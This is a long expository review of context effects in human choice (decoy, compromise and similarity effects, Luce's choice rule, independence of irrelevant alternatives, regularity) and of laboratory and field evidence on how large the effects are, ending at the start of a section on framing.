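# Context effects in human choice: evidence, models and delegation to algorithms

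## What are context effects, and which rules of rational choice do they break?

A context effect is a change in what people choose that is caused by the circumstances of the choice rather than the options themselves. A shopper who hesitates between two laptops may settle on one of them after the shop adds a third that almost nobody wants. A patient may accept an operation when the surgeon quotes the survival rate and refuse it when the surgeon quotes the death rate. People may also answer a survey question differently if another question came first. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers study these effects because they have practical uses and because they conflict with the standard theory of choice. *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) describes that theory as one in which each option has a value and the decision maker takes the option with the highest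 value. The other options available should not affect how much an option is worth.

The best-studied context effects come from the choice set, meaning the options on offer at the moment of choice.

### Two laptops and a third

Suppose laptops differ only in speed and battery life, each rated from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Laptop A scores 40 for speed and 60 for battery life, written (40, 60), and laptop B scores (60, 40). Buyers who see only these two split evenly between them.

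Now add laptop D at (55, 35). B beats D on both attributes, while A beats D on battery life but is slower. D is a decoy, B is its target and A is the competitor. The attraction effect occurs when adding such a decoy makes people more likely to choose the target, so here B should gain. Huber, Payne and Puto first demonstrated the effect in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982), where students chose among products such as beers and cars.

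If D is replaced with laptop E at (80, 20), which is very fast but has a short battery life, B becomes the middle option. E is not obviously worse overall than the others. In the compromise effect, an option gains by becoming the middle one, so B should gain again. Simonson (1989) predicted this in *Choice Based on Reasons*, reasoning that buyers who are unsure which attribute matters more look for a choice they can justify, and a middle option is easy to justify.

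In the last example, laptop N at (62, 38), a near-copy of B, replaces E. Buyers who like B will like N about as much, so N should draw most of its buyers from B. B then loses share relative to its dissimilar rival A, which is called the similarity effect.

The definitions overlap. N also makes B a middle option, since 60 lies between 40 and 62, and 40 lies between 60 and 38. B should then gain on A under the compromise effect but lose ground to A under the similarity effect. D also fits two definitions, because it is a dominated option but is close enough to B, at five points away on each attribute, to count as a similar one. Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues point out such conflicts in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects* and ask researchers to state whether they expect an effect to occur in a given set or only hold that it can. The definitions contain no threshold at which a near-copy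 becomes an extreme option.

Dominance also depends on how the buyer compares the options. A buyer who simply adds the two ratings gives A and B 100 points each and D 90, so D is worse than both by the same margin. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) shows that a decoy rectangle can be dominated by only one of two others when people compare widths and heights, yet be equally inferior to both when they compare areas. The asymmetry that is supposed to help B exists only for buyers who look at speed and battery life separately, or who for some other reason find B's advantage over D easier to see than A's.

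### Luce's rule and the red bus

Real choices vary from one occasion to the next, so the rules that context effects break are rules about probabilities. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed the simplest one. Each option x has a positive strength v(x), and the probability of choosing x from a choice set S is its part of the total strength on offer:

P(x | S) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over every option y in S)

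If A and B each have strength 1 and a new option has strength 0.5, the new option gets 0.5/2.5, or 20%, of buyers, and A and B keep 40% each. The new option takes buyers from both in proportion to their previous shares.

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B cancels the sum and leaves P(A | S) / P(B | S) = v(A) / v(B), whatever else S contains. This property, called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), means that the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are present. Conversely, if IIA holds and no choice probability is zero, there are strengths that reproduce the choice probabilities through Luce's formula. Some authors use the name for a looser condition. Busemeyer, Gluth and colleagues, for instance, in *Cognitive and Neural Bases of Multi-attribute, Multi-Alternative, Value-based Decisions*, require only that the more popular of two options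 stay the more popular when a third is added. A change from 60/40 to 55/45 would meet this condition but not the one about odds. Here, IIA refers to the condition about odds.

Economists usually write v(x) as an exponential, e^u(x), and call the result the multinomial logit model. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, describe it as extensively used in economics and other fields. The model has a well-known flaw. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is identical except for its paint. The three options have equal strength, so under Luce's rule each gets a third, and driving drops from 50% to 33%. Intuitively, driving should stay at 50%, with 25% for each bus. But then the odds of the car over the red bus change from 1:1 to 2:1, which violates IIA. Laptop N, like the blue bus,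 closely resembles an existing option. Daniel McFadden made the bus example famous in 1974, and Gérard Debreu had raised the same kind of objection in a 1960 review of Luce's book.

Another early example, which Luce and Patrick Suppes credited to the statistician L. J. Savage, involves a child who cannot decide between a pony and a bicycle. Given a choice between that bicycle and the same one with a speedometer, the child almost always takes the one with the speedometer. Under Luce's rule, the bicycle with the speedometer must then have a far greater strength than the plain bicycle. Because the pony and the plain bicycle have about equal strength, the rule predicts that the child will also choose the bicycle with the speedometer over the pony nearly every time. This prediction seems implausible, since a speedometer adds little to a bicycle's appeal compared with the difference between a bicycle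 and a pony.

Huber and colleagues noticed that a decoy creates the same problem for Luce's formula. Buyers almost always choose B over D, so D's strength must be tiny compared with B's. But D is faster than A, and some buyers would choose it over A, so D's strength can't be tiny compared with A's. Since A and B are equally strong, no set of strengths can meet both conditions, and the formula fails even when buyers compare only two laptops at a time.

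### Regularity and random utility

A weaker rule, regularity, still holds in the red bus example. Regularity is the condition that adding an option cannot raise the probability of choosing one already there. Formally, P(x | S) is at least P(x | T) whenever T contains everything in S and more. Adding the blue bus halves the red bus's share and leaves the car's unchanged, so neither share rises.

The usual reason to expect regularity is that random utility models imply it. In these models, the values of the options vary between people or moments, but their distribution does not depend on the choice set. With a finite list of options, this is equivalent to drawing a ranking at random and choosing the highest-ranked option available. The commuter's choices fit this model if half the draws rank the car first and the other half rank both buses above the car, with the colours in random order. Any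 ranking that puts B above both A and D also puts B above A, so every draw that selects B from all three options also selects B from the pair A and B. Adding D therefore cannot raise the probability of choosing B, as regularity requires.

Luce's rule is a random utility model. If each option's total is a fixed value plus an independent random amount drawn from the double exponential distribution, a lopsided bell-like curve, and the option with the largest total is chosen, the choice probabilities are exactly those in Luce's formula. Yellott (1977) examined this connection in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. So Luce's rule implies random utility, and random utility implies regularity, but the reverse is not true in either case.

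The commuter example shows that random utility can hold without Luce's rule. Regularity can also hold without random utility, but only with at least four options, because the two conditions are equivalent when there are three. Suppose x's share is 50% when the only other option is w, 30% when either y or z is added, and 5% when both are added. Each addition lowers x's share, which is consistent with regularity. But if random rankings produced these shares, the probability that x ranks above w and below both y and z would be 50 − 30 − 30 + 5 = −5%, which is impossible, so no distribution of rankings can produce them.

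Any choice pattern that violates regularity also violates IIA, provided no probability is zero. If B's share rises when an option is added, keeping the odds between A and B constant would require A's share to rise in the same proportion, and the shares would then total more than 100%.

Tversky's 1972 account of the similarity effect, elimination by aspects, is a random utility model. The chooser picks a desirable feature at random, discards the options that lack it, and repeats until one option is left. In 1977 Luce wrote that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that data had not refuted. The attraction effect later provided data that violated it. Huber and colleagues suggested that nobody had seen a violation earlier because a new option normally takes buyers for itself, and this loss hides any increase it causes in another option's share. Their decoys attracted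 only about 2% of choices, so little of the increase was hidden.

Regularity can fail for ordinary reasons. In 1974, Ruth Corbin and A. A. J. Marley gave the example of a diner who never orders the most expensive dish. When the restaurant adds a more expensive one, the diner may switch to the dish that was previously the most expensive. The diner is following a rule about the whole menu, but a decoy can lead buyers to choose laptop B without any such rule.

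### Relative and absolute share

A third option breaks IIA if it changes B's relative share, which is B's share among buyers of A or B only. It also breaks regularity if it raises B's absolute share, which is its share among all buyers. The table shows both shares for the laptops, starting from an even split. The figures are invented to illustrate each pattern.

| Choice set | A | B | Third option | B's relative share | B's absolute share | IIA | Regularity |
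|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 50 | – | 50% | 50% | – | – |
| With D, under Luce's rule | 47 | 47 | 6 | 50% | 47% | holds | holds |
| With D, weaker attraction | 44 | 50 | 6 | 53% | 50% | broken | holds |
| With D, stronger attraction | 40 | 58 | 2 | 59% | 58% | broken | broken |
| With E, compromise | 35 | 45 | 20 | 56% | 45% | broken | holds |
| With N, similarity | 50 | 25 | 25 | 33% | 25% | broken | holds |

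At 44/50/6, the decoy has taken all its buyers from A. The ratio of A's share to B's has changed, so IIA fails, but B has no more buyers than before. Random rankings can produce this result: 44% of buyers rank A first, 50% rank B first, and 6% rank D first, A second and B last. Those 6% prefer D to a laptop that beats it on both attributes, which is odd, but random utility alone doesn't restrict how rankings relate to attributes. At 40/58/2, no distribution of rankings can produce the result, because B's share has risen by eight percentage points, and adding an option cannot raise B's share if the rankings stay fixed.

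Simonson stated his prediction about the compromise effect in relative terms because E is a serious option and will take some of B's buyers, so B's absolute share may rise or fall. The relative gain is still odd. For random rankings to yield 35/45/20 from an even split, 15 of the 20 buyers who like E best must prefer A to B. These buyers are the keenest on speed, yet three-quarters of them would have to pick the slower of the two remaining laptops. Tversky and Simonson proved a theorem based on this intuition. Suppose that people who rank the extreme option first are at least as likely as everyone else to prefer the middle option to the far one. Then random utility rules out the compromise effect, even in relative share. The effect therefore contradicts the combination of random utility and this plausible assumption about tastes.

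Davis-Stober and colleagues call a change in relative share a weak effect and a change in absolute share a strong one, and complain that many papers are unclear about which they report. Cai and Pleskac (2023), in *Where are the context effects?*, combined 23 papers and found that all three effects reliably moved relative shares, while the attraction and compromise effects moved absolute shares only weakly. The evidence against IIA is therefore much stronger than the evidence against regularity.

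Many recent studies never show A and B alone. They compare two sets of three options, one that adds a decoy for A and one that adds a decoy for B. This doubles the chance of seeing a difference and keeps the number of options constant. If the choice between A and B differs across the two sets, it breaks IIA. That difference alone cannot break regularity, because regularity applies only to a set and a larger set that contains it, and neither of these sets contains the other.

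The way relative shares are averaged can determine whether a context effect appears. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, give the example of a person who chooses the target 30 times and the competitor 20 times in one set, then the target 10 times and the competitor 15 times in the other. The target's relative shares are 60% and 40%, which average to 50%, indicating no effect. Pooling the counts first gives 40 out of 75, or 53%, which indicates an effect. Katsimpokis and colleagues used the simple average and a measure of absolute share to reanalyse five published studies, some of which had pooled their counts. The results changed qualitatively in at least a quarter of cases.

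### Groups and individuals

Most of these shares describe groups, and a group can break IIA even if every member obeys it. A shift in the shares therefore need not mean that anyone changed their mind. Suppose half the buyers care mostly about battery life, with strengths of 9 for A and 1 for B, and the other half care mostly about speed, with the strengths reversed. Between A and B, the group splits evenly. N is then added, with the same strength as B for every buyer. Each buyer follows Luce's rule, so each buyer's odds between A and B don't change. But the battery group now chooses A, B and N with probabilities of about 82%, 9% and 9%, and the speed group with about 5%, 47% and 47%. The overall shares are roughly 44%, 28% and 28%, and B's share of the buyers who choose A or B has dropped from 50% to 39%. The group shows a similarity effect, though no individual buyer does, because N draws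 mostly from the half that preferred B.

Davis-Stober and colleagues show that when two people's choices are averaged, the relative shares can hide a similarity effect that both people show or produce one that neither shows. A group's absolute share, by contrast, is the average of its members' probabilities, so B's share cannot rise when D is added unless at least one member becomes more likely to choose B. A rise from 50% to 58%, in the same people or in groups formed at random, therefore means that the decoy made at least some individuals more likely to choose B.

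A decoy can raise B's share without reversing anyone's preference. Suppose half the buyers each choose B with probability 20% and the other half with probability 80%, and the decoy raises these probabilities to 28% and 88%. B's overall share rises from 50% to 58%, but the buyers who leaned towards A still do.

Testing the same people twice helps, but it adds noise. When Huber and colleagues asked 93 of their students to choose again without the decoys, the target's share was 53%, compared with 56% with them. In 69 cases a student chose the target with the decoy present and the competitor without it, and in 40 cases the reverse. People who find two options about equally good will often answer differently two weeks later, so a single switch in the expected direction is weak evidence about the person who made it. Separating a decoy's influence from this random variation takes many choices by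 the same person. One such study, cited by Davis-Stober and colleagues, tested random utility for each person separately and found strong evidence against it for four of 141 participants.

### Descriptions, questions and starting points

IIA and regularity both compare one choice set with another. A framing effect is a change of preference caused by describing the same options differently, so it can occur within a single set. For example, a shop might list B's battery rating as 40 out of 100 or as 60 points short of the maximum. If more people buy B under the first label, their choices violate the assumption that two descriptions of the same thing lead to the same choice. They do not violate IIA or regularity, because the set is {A, B} in both cases. An effect of question order violates a different assumption, that asking about one matter does not change the answer to the next. A buyer who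 has just answered a question about long train journeys, for instance, may give battery life more weight.

Busemeyer and colleagues describe a case that is harder to classify. A person owns laptop R and must exchange it for A or B. The person tends to take whichever one resembles R. Changing R changes the starting point, but not the options on offer or their descriptions. The categories also interact. Busemeyer and colleagues note that a layout that leads people to compare options attribute by attribute, instead of one whole option at a time, can reverse the similarity effect.

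## How large and how reliable are the effects, in the laboratory and in real purchases?

The first attraction experiment used brief written descriptions instead of real products. Huber and colleagues asked 153 business students to choose between options within each of six categories, which were cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, rolls of film and television sets. The descriptions gave two attributes for each option, such as the price and quality of a six-pack of beer. They put decoys in several positions relative to the target to learn why decoys work.

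Laptops A, at (40, 60), and B, the target at (60, 40), illustrate these positions. A range decoy at (60, 30) is as fast as B but has a shorter battery life. It widens the range of battery ratings from 20 points to 30, which may make A's 20-point lead over B look smaller. A frequency decoy at (50, 40) has B's battery life and a speed halfway between A's and B's. It adds another level of speed, which may draw attention to speed or make B's lead in it look larger. Laptop D, at (55, 35), both widens the battery range and adds a level of speed, but buyers have to check two attributes to notice that B beats it.

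One car attracted 44% of students without a decoy and 66% with a range decoy. *Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)*, an online summary of the paper, reports an average gain of 9.2 percentage points. Range decoys added 13 points, decoys like D added 8 and frequency decoys added 4, so shrinking the competitor's advantage seems to work better than drawing attention to the target's. The gain was only three points among the students who chose twice, but Huber and colleagues suspect that many of them repeated their earlier choices, which would make this figure an underestimate.

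Simonson then tested his prediction that people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one. They tended to, and both the compromise effect and the attraction effect were stronger among participants who expected to justify their choices to others. A buyer who doesn't know whether a colleague cares more about speed or battery life can still justify choosing B by pointing out that it beats D on both. A middle option is also safe for such a buyer, because it cannot be very far from what the colleague would have wanted.

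In 1992 Simonson and Tversky published what became the standard example of the compromise effect. One group chose between a camera at about $170 and a better one at about $240, and split evenly. When a second group could also choose a model at about $470, 22% took the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the middle one's share rose from 50% to 72%. Its share of all choices also rose, by seven points, but with about a hundred people in each group, chance could easily produce a rise of that size.

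Researchers soon found that the size of the attraction effect varied considerably. Mishra, Umesh and Stem (1993), in *Antecedents of the Attraction Effect*, studied choices of beer, cars and television sets and explained much of the variation with seven variables. These included participants' knowledge of the product, their involvement in the task, the decoy's similarity to the target and how popular they believed the decoy to be. Huber and colleagues had already suggested that the decoy's perceived popularity might matter. A participant who assumes that every listed option has buyers, and who wants to choose what others choose, may take the decoy's presence as a sign that people like that kind of product.

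### Replacing numbers with pictures and tastes

Simonson and Tversky also proposed trade-off contrast as an explanation of the attraction effect. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) illustrates it with three cars. The first does 25 miles per gallon and costs $25,000, the second does 35 and costs $35,000, and the third does 36 and costs $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second looks like a bargain next to the third. But a buyer can make this calculation only if both attributes are numbers, and shoppers often judge at least one by looking, tasting or touching.

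Frederick and colleagues therefore ran 19 studies in which at least one attribute was not a number. In one, participants tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a sweet soft drink, and some also tasted grape Kool-Aid at half strength. The diluted drink was a decoy for regular grape, yet the share choosing regular grape fell from 53% to 39%. Frederick and colleagues call such a loss a repulsion effect.

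Across the 19 studies, the target's absolute share rose in three, fell in 14 and stayed the same in two, with an average loss of about six points. Part of that loss occurred because up to 13% of participants chose the decoy, and some of them would otherwise have chosen the target. The target's relative share fell by about three points on average, though it rose in seven studies. Neither measure shows an attraction effect. Only one of the individual losses, for a bottled water whose decoy had the brand name Duck Fart, was statistically significant.

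Other studies in the series compared numbers and pictures directly. Participants could choose a 73% chance of winning $197 or a 28% chance of winning $516, and the decoy was a 23% chance of winning $507. When the probabilities were written as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 gamble from 14% to 28%. When they were shown as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it. A version with smaller prizes gave the same pattern. The difference between formats was larger for television sets. A decoy raised the share choosing a $350 set from 33% to 57% when picture quality was given as numerical ratings, but lowered it from 53% to 35% when participants saw photographs of the picture.

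However, the photographs also affected choices when there was no decoy. The cheaper television was chosen by 33% of participants who saw ratings and 53% of those who saw photographs. The difference in quality probably looked smaller in the photographs, so the two groups did not face quite the same choice. Frederick and colleagues repeated the study with about 4,000 people browsing the web and again found attraction with ratings and none with photographs, but this time no repulsion. The attraction with ratings appeared only after they corrected for people who seemed to be answering at random. Before the correction, the target's share was 29% without the decoy and 28% with it.

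Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five cases that used only numbers, two of the five that added pictures or verbal descriptions to the numbers, and none of the 27 in which participants could see or experience at least one attribute directly. They also failed to replicate five published demonstrations with realistic products, two of them by Simonson and Tversky. Another of the five used the example that opens Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* (2008), in which a decoy raised the target's share from 32% to 84% in a class of business students.

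Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in the same year after testing 91 choice scenarios. *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments* (Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino, 2024) reports that 24% of the scenarios that used only numbers produced a significant attraction effect, compared with 4% of those that used pictures or words. The low rate for numbers weakens the claim that the effect is robust in numerical scenarios, its usual setting. But whether a scenario reaches significance depends on how many people take part, so a count of significant results is a poor measure of the effect's size.

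### The conditions a decoy has to meet

Huber, Payne and Puto replied in 2014 that many of these studies had not tested the effect fairly. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* lists the obstacles they identified. Participants may already have a strong preference between the target and the competitor, or may fail to notice that the target beats the decoy. They may differ in which attributes they care about. They may also like the decoy, or dislike it so much that it affects how they see the other options. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, illustrates the last of these with a rotten apple in a choice of fruit.

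Several of the 2014 studies do have these problems. One used a mouldy orange as a decoy, and another used jelly beans that tasted of earwax. In the bottled water study, 70% of participants already preferred the target before the decoy appeared. The reply explains the gambles less well. Almost nobody chose the decoy there, so participants evidently saw that it was worse. A decoy with the same odds and prize had also worked when the odds were shown as numbers. In 2021, Trendl and colleagues tested the effect with films, taking care to meet all the conditions in the reply, and found that it was almost exactly zero.

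If the reply is right about every failed study, the attraction effect would occur only when shoppers are torn between two products and see at once that a third is worse than one of them, without finding it repellent. Many choices in shops will not meet these conditions.

*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* adds the condition that the decoy must lose clearly to the target but not to the competitor when people compare the options in pairs. Participants had to find the largest shape on a screen. Earlier studies with rectangles had found attraction when the shapes stood in a row and repulsion when they formed a triangle. The new experiments found attraction even in a triangle when they used star-like shapes, which made the decoy much easier to tell from the target than from the competitor. Rectangles in a triangle produced no effect on average. This supports the view that visible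 dominance matters more than whether the options are pictures, at least when there is a correct answer.

### Amounts and kinds

Some pictures of products produce large attraction effects. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, distinguish between visual attributes that people perceive as amounts, such as length or volume, and those they perceive only as kinds, such as colour or shape. People can see that one bottle is twice as big as another, but they can't compare the colours of a green bottle and a red one in that way. Brendl and colleagues expected decoys to work for attributes perceived as amounts, because a large amount looks larger, or better, next to a smaller one.

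In their main experiment, almost 1,500 people imagined buying olive oil. They saw a photograph, with no numbers on display, of a big, expensive bottle and a small, cheap one, both full. Some people also saw a decoy, which was the same size and price as one of the bottles but contained less oil. Adding a half-empty big bottle raised the full big bottle's share from 42.5% to 69.9%, and adding a half-empty small bottle raised the full small bottle's share from 57.5% to 80.1%. These are relative shares, which exclude the 24 people who chose a decoy. But even if all 24 had seen the big decoy, the full big bottle's absolute share would still have been about 67%, so the result violates regularity as well as IIA.

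The effect also persisted when the researchers added price tags, moved the decoy to the side or put the competitor between the target and the decoy. They also found it with seats on a theatre plan, pool tables in a game of chance and photographic prints of different sizes and resolutions. Everyone in these three experiments saw a decoy, and an option's share was 19, 11 and 29 percentage points higher, respectively, when the decoy favoured that option than when it favoured the competitor. Each difference combines the effects of two decoys, so a single decoy may have moved shares by about half as much.

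The effect reversed when the options differed in kind rather than amount. Adding a less attractive scarf in a similar style reduced the target scarf's share from 64.8% to 55.2%. A badly spaced version of a logo reduced the original's share from 55.0% to 46.0%, and a distorted arrow reduced the share of a sign in the same colours from 40.3% to 31.5%. The scarf result is hard to interpret because 577 of about 1,500 participants preferred the supposed decoy to the target, and the analysis excluded them and another 100 who had no preference. Some of the remaining participants may still have liked both scarves, so the loss could be a similarity effect. That explanation does not fit the logos and signs, where fewer than 2% of the people who saw the decoy chose it.

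Repulsion may occur because people group the target and the decoy together. If one of two blue shirts hanging next to a white one is ugly, people may think less of blue shirts in general. Simonson called this tainting in a 2014 comment on the debate.

The distinction between amounts and kinds explains why half-empty bottles attract buyers and distorted signs repel them. It doesn't explain why Frederick and colleagues found no attraction effect for gambles shown as wheels, since the shaded part of a wheel is also an amount. Difficulty combining a picture with a number isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the olive oil effect persisted with price tags. The wheel result is still unexplained, but it doesn't refute the account of Brendl and colleagues, who regard amounts as helpful to the attraction effect but neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

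### Layout, order and time

People's choices between options described only by numbers can change when the same numbers are arranged differently. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth, in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, review studies that presented options in a table, with either one option per row or one per column. With one option per row, people showed attraction and compromise effects, but the similarity effect reversed. With one option per column, they showed the similarity effect, the attraction effect was weak or absent, and the compromise effect reversed. A shop could therefore change which effects its customers show by swapping the rows and columns of a comparison table.

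Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, tested layout again. In a registered report, a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data, so the results do not affect whether the study is published. Hasan and colleagues found a robust attraction effect across their conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics, but not on whether the display grouped information by option or by attribute. Lang adds that the effect was weaker with graphics and strongest when the decoy came first, the target second and the competitor third, an order that puts the target directly next to the decoy it beats.

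This only partly conflicts with the studies in Spektor and colleagues' review, because the registered report tested only the attraction effect, and the clearest reversals in the earlier studies were in the other two effects. Lang's review also lists two studies in which the compromise effect was stronger when the display grouped information by attribute. It is therefore now doubtful that layout controls the attraction effect, but the claim that it controls the compromise effect still has support.

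The effects also depend on how long people take to decide. When experimenters set a deadline, the attraction and compromise effects shrink, while the similarity effect appears even when people have only a quarter of a second. In eight experiments without deadlines, people's fastest decisions showed repulsion and their slower ones showed attraction. Spektor and colleagues conclude that the attraction and compromise effects need time to develop. They also note that people who show one of these two effects tend to show the other, and tend not to show the similarity effect.

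Kato and colleagues, however, cite experiments in which careful thought weakened the attraction effect. The effect was stronger in people who rely on intuition and in people who had just done a tiring mental task. Both sets of findings could be right. People need a moment to notice that the target beats the decoy, but with more thought they may realise that this has no bearing on the choice between the target and the competitor.

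The effects also change when people learn about gambles by trying them out instead of reading about them. Spektor and colleagues report that the compromise effect then reverses and the attraction effect weakens, disappears or reverses, while the similarity effect stays the same. Shoppers learn about the brands they buy repeatedly in much the same way.

### Spending real money

Lang reviewed 460 tests of 15 context effects in leading marketing journals and found that researchers still seldom make participants pay for what they choose. In studies that Lang cites, the attraction effect was larger when the choice had real consequences, while the compromise effect was smaller in two studies and about the same in a third. Letting people buy nothing also weakened the compromise effect, but results for the attraction effect differed between studies. Some people who choose a middle option in an experiment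 might leave a real shop without buying. Hypothetical choices may therefore exaggerate the compromise effect and understate the attraction effect, although only a few studies have tested this.

The largest body of evidence from real shops concerns wine. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British supermarket chain over three months in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*. They measured quality by ratings on Vivino, a wine app, and picked 20 pairs of popular wines that customers chose about equally often, where one wine was cheaper and the other was rated higher. For each pair, they tested whether customers' choices depended on the other wines available.

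Customers became slightly more likely to choose the cheaper wine of a pair when it had both a lower price and a higher rating than the average of the other wines. They also became more likely to choose the better wine when it beat the average on both. The regression results correspond to a shift of about two percentage points for the cheaper wine and one for the better wine. The shift was larger when the target beat more of the other wines. Frequent wine buyers showed almost no effect, which fits the laboratory finding that product knowledge protects against decoys. Devine and colleagues estimate that, for the choices they studied, a shift of one or two points towards the more expensive wines would have brought in about £19,000 over the three months.

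The purchase records do not show what was on the shelves, so Devine and colleagues inferred each choice set from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. This method misses any wine that nobody bought, which is what an ideal decoy would be. Supermarkets also choose wines to suit local customers. The analysis adjusted for the number, price and quality of the wines and for weekends, but not for the shop or its customers, so some of the small shift could reflect differences between neighbourhoods. The study measured relative share, so its result is evidence against IIA but not against regularity.

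Kato and colleagues avoided the problem of non-random stock by running a randomised trial on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese website where fans pay artists a monthly subscription. An artist might offer a basic plan for 300 yen and a better one for 500 yen. The decoy was a third plan that cost more, say 1,000 yen, but gave the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. The researchers emailed 7,584 artists to suggest adding such a plan and did not email 994 others.

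Only 4.4% of the artists who got the email added a decoy, compared with 0.9% of the others. The analysis estimates a decoy's effect by dividing the difference in sales between the two groups by this 3.5-percentage-point gap, which makes any chance difference almost 30 times larger. Across all artists, the estimated effect on sales narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.054). It was significant only for artists whose earlier sales were in the middle half. Kato and colleagues report a 5.7% increase for this group, but the coefficient is 5.75 on the logarithm of sales, which would mean a decoy multiplies sales by about 300. Adding a plan to a subscription page could not do that, so the trial does not provide a usable estimate of the effect's size.

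The result also looks unlike an attraction effect. Estimated sales rose because artists gained subscribers, whereas a decoy should move subscribers from the cheaper plan to the better one (the target). The experiment showed some sign of this shift in the middle group (p = 0.049) but not across all artists (p = 0.32). The 1,000-yen plan may not be a true decoy either, because a fan who wants to support an artist has a good reason to pay more for the same rewards. Separate observational data from the website do fit an attraction effect, since new subscribers had 1.7 times the odds of choosing the target over the cheaper plan when a decoy was available. But the artists in those data chose whether to add a decoy, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways.

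### Choosing between patients

Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025), in *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, tested whether professional training protects people from decoys when the stakes are high. Participants had to decide which of several patients should get the last ventilator in a hypothetical shortage during the Covid-19 pandemic. Patient A had a 25% chance of survival with the ventilator and a life expectancy of 11 years after recovery, while patient B had a 21% chance and 15 years. Some participants also saw a decoy, patient D, with a 16% chance and 13 years, who was worse off than B on both counts but had a longer life expectancy than A.

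Among 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians, 37% chose B when only A and B needed the ventilator, and 45% chose B when D needed it too. This is a clear rise in B's absolute share, and only 1% chose D. Among laypeople, B's share rose from 38% to 48%. In another version for laypeople, where the scarce treatment was the drug remdesivir and every figure was one unit higher, adding D made almost no difference to B's share (41% and 42%). Chance alone could produce a gap of this size between the two versions, because each group had only about 330 people, so the contrast is weak evidence that the effect is fragile.

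The laypeople's experiment also tested the compromise effect by adding patient E, who had a 16% chance of survival and a life expectancy of 22 years, which made B the middle option. B's relative share was 39% without E and 37% with E, so there was no compromise effect. E may have been too good an option, since multiplying the chance of survival by the years gained gives about 3.5 years for E, 3.2 for B and 2.8 for A. About a quarter of participants chose E.

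Heydari and colleagues also asked participants which rationing policy a hospital should follow. Many favoured giving the ventilator to the patient with the best chance of survival, or to the one with the highest product of survival chance and life expectancy. The first policy selects A and the second selects B, whether or not D is present. Participants' choices often conflicted with the policies they endorsed, and Heydari and colleagues argue that hospitals should set rules in advance and have independent people apply them. The choices were hypothetical, though, and a clinician at a bedside would know much more about each patient than survival chance and life expectancy.

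### Comparing the sizes

Cai and Pleskac analysed 29,538 observations and found that the effects depended on where the options lay relative to one another. Almost all the studies had used one particular arrangement. The strong effects on relative share and weak effects on absolute share in their analysis therefore describe a narrow set of designs, and do not give a single figure that applies everywhere.

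The table shows changes in the share of the option predicted to gain. In the 1982 experiment, relative and absolute shares are nearly equal because so few students chose a decoy.

| Source | Choice | Expected effect | Share before | Share after | Change in points | Type of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Notes on (Huber et al. 1982)* | Six products, separate groups | Attraction | – | – | +9 (average) | nearly equal |
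| Huber and colleagues | Six products, same students twice | Attraction | 53% | 56% | +3 | nearly equal |
| Simonson and Tversky | Cameras | Compromise | 50% | 72% | +22 | relative |
| Simonson and Tversky | Cameras | Compromise | 50% | 57% | +7 | absolute |
| Frederick and colleagues | Gambles, odds as numbers | Attraction | 14% | 28% | +14 | absolute |
| Frederick and colleagues | Gambles, odds on a wheel | Attraction | 24% | 26% | +2 | absolute |
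| Frederick and colleagues | Televisions, quality as a rating | Attraction | 33% | 57% | +24 | absolute |
| Frederick and colleagues | Televisions, quality in a photograph | Attraction | 53% | 35% | −18 | absolute |
| Frederick and colleagues | 19 studies with non-numerical attributes | Attraction | – | – | −6 (average) | absolute |
| Brendl and colleagues | Olive oil, big bottle as target | Attraction | 42.5% | 69.9% | +27 | relative |
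| Brendl and colleagues | Arrow signs | Attraction | 40.3% | 31.5% | −9 | relative |
| Heydari and colleagues | Ventilator, clinicians | Attraction | 37% | 45% | +8 | absolute |
| Heydari and colleagues | Ventilator, laypeople | Attraction | 38% | 48% | +10 | absolute |
| Heydari and colleagues | Remdesivir, laypeople | Attraction | 41% | 42% | +1 | absolute |
| Heydari and colleagues | Both treatments, laypeople | Compromise | 39% | 37% | −2 | relative |
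| Devine and colleagues | Supermarket wine | Attraction | about 50% | 51–52% | +1 to +2 | relative |

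## How do wording and the way of asking change preferences?

Framing effects violate description invariance, the rule that different descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman apply the rule to any two descriptions that the chooser would, on reflection, recognise as equivalent. They count it among four main assumptions behind the standard theory of choice under risk. The others are cancellation (people ignore any outcome the options share), transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and dominance (people should choose an option that is at least as good in every case and better in at least one). Many theorists had already given up cancellation, and some had given up transitivity. Tversky and Kahneman argue that a theory without invariance and dominance might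 fit behaviour but would no longer describe rational choice.

### The disease problem

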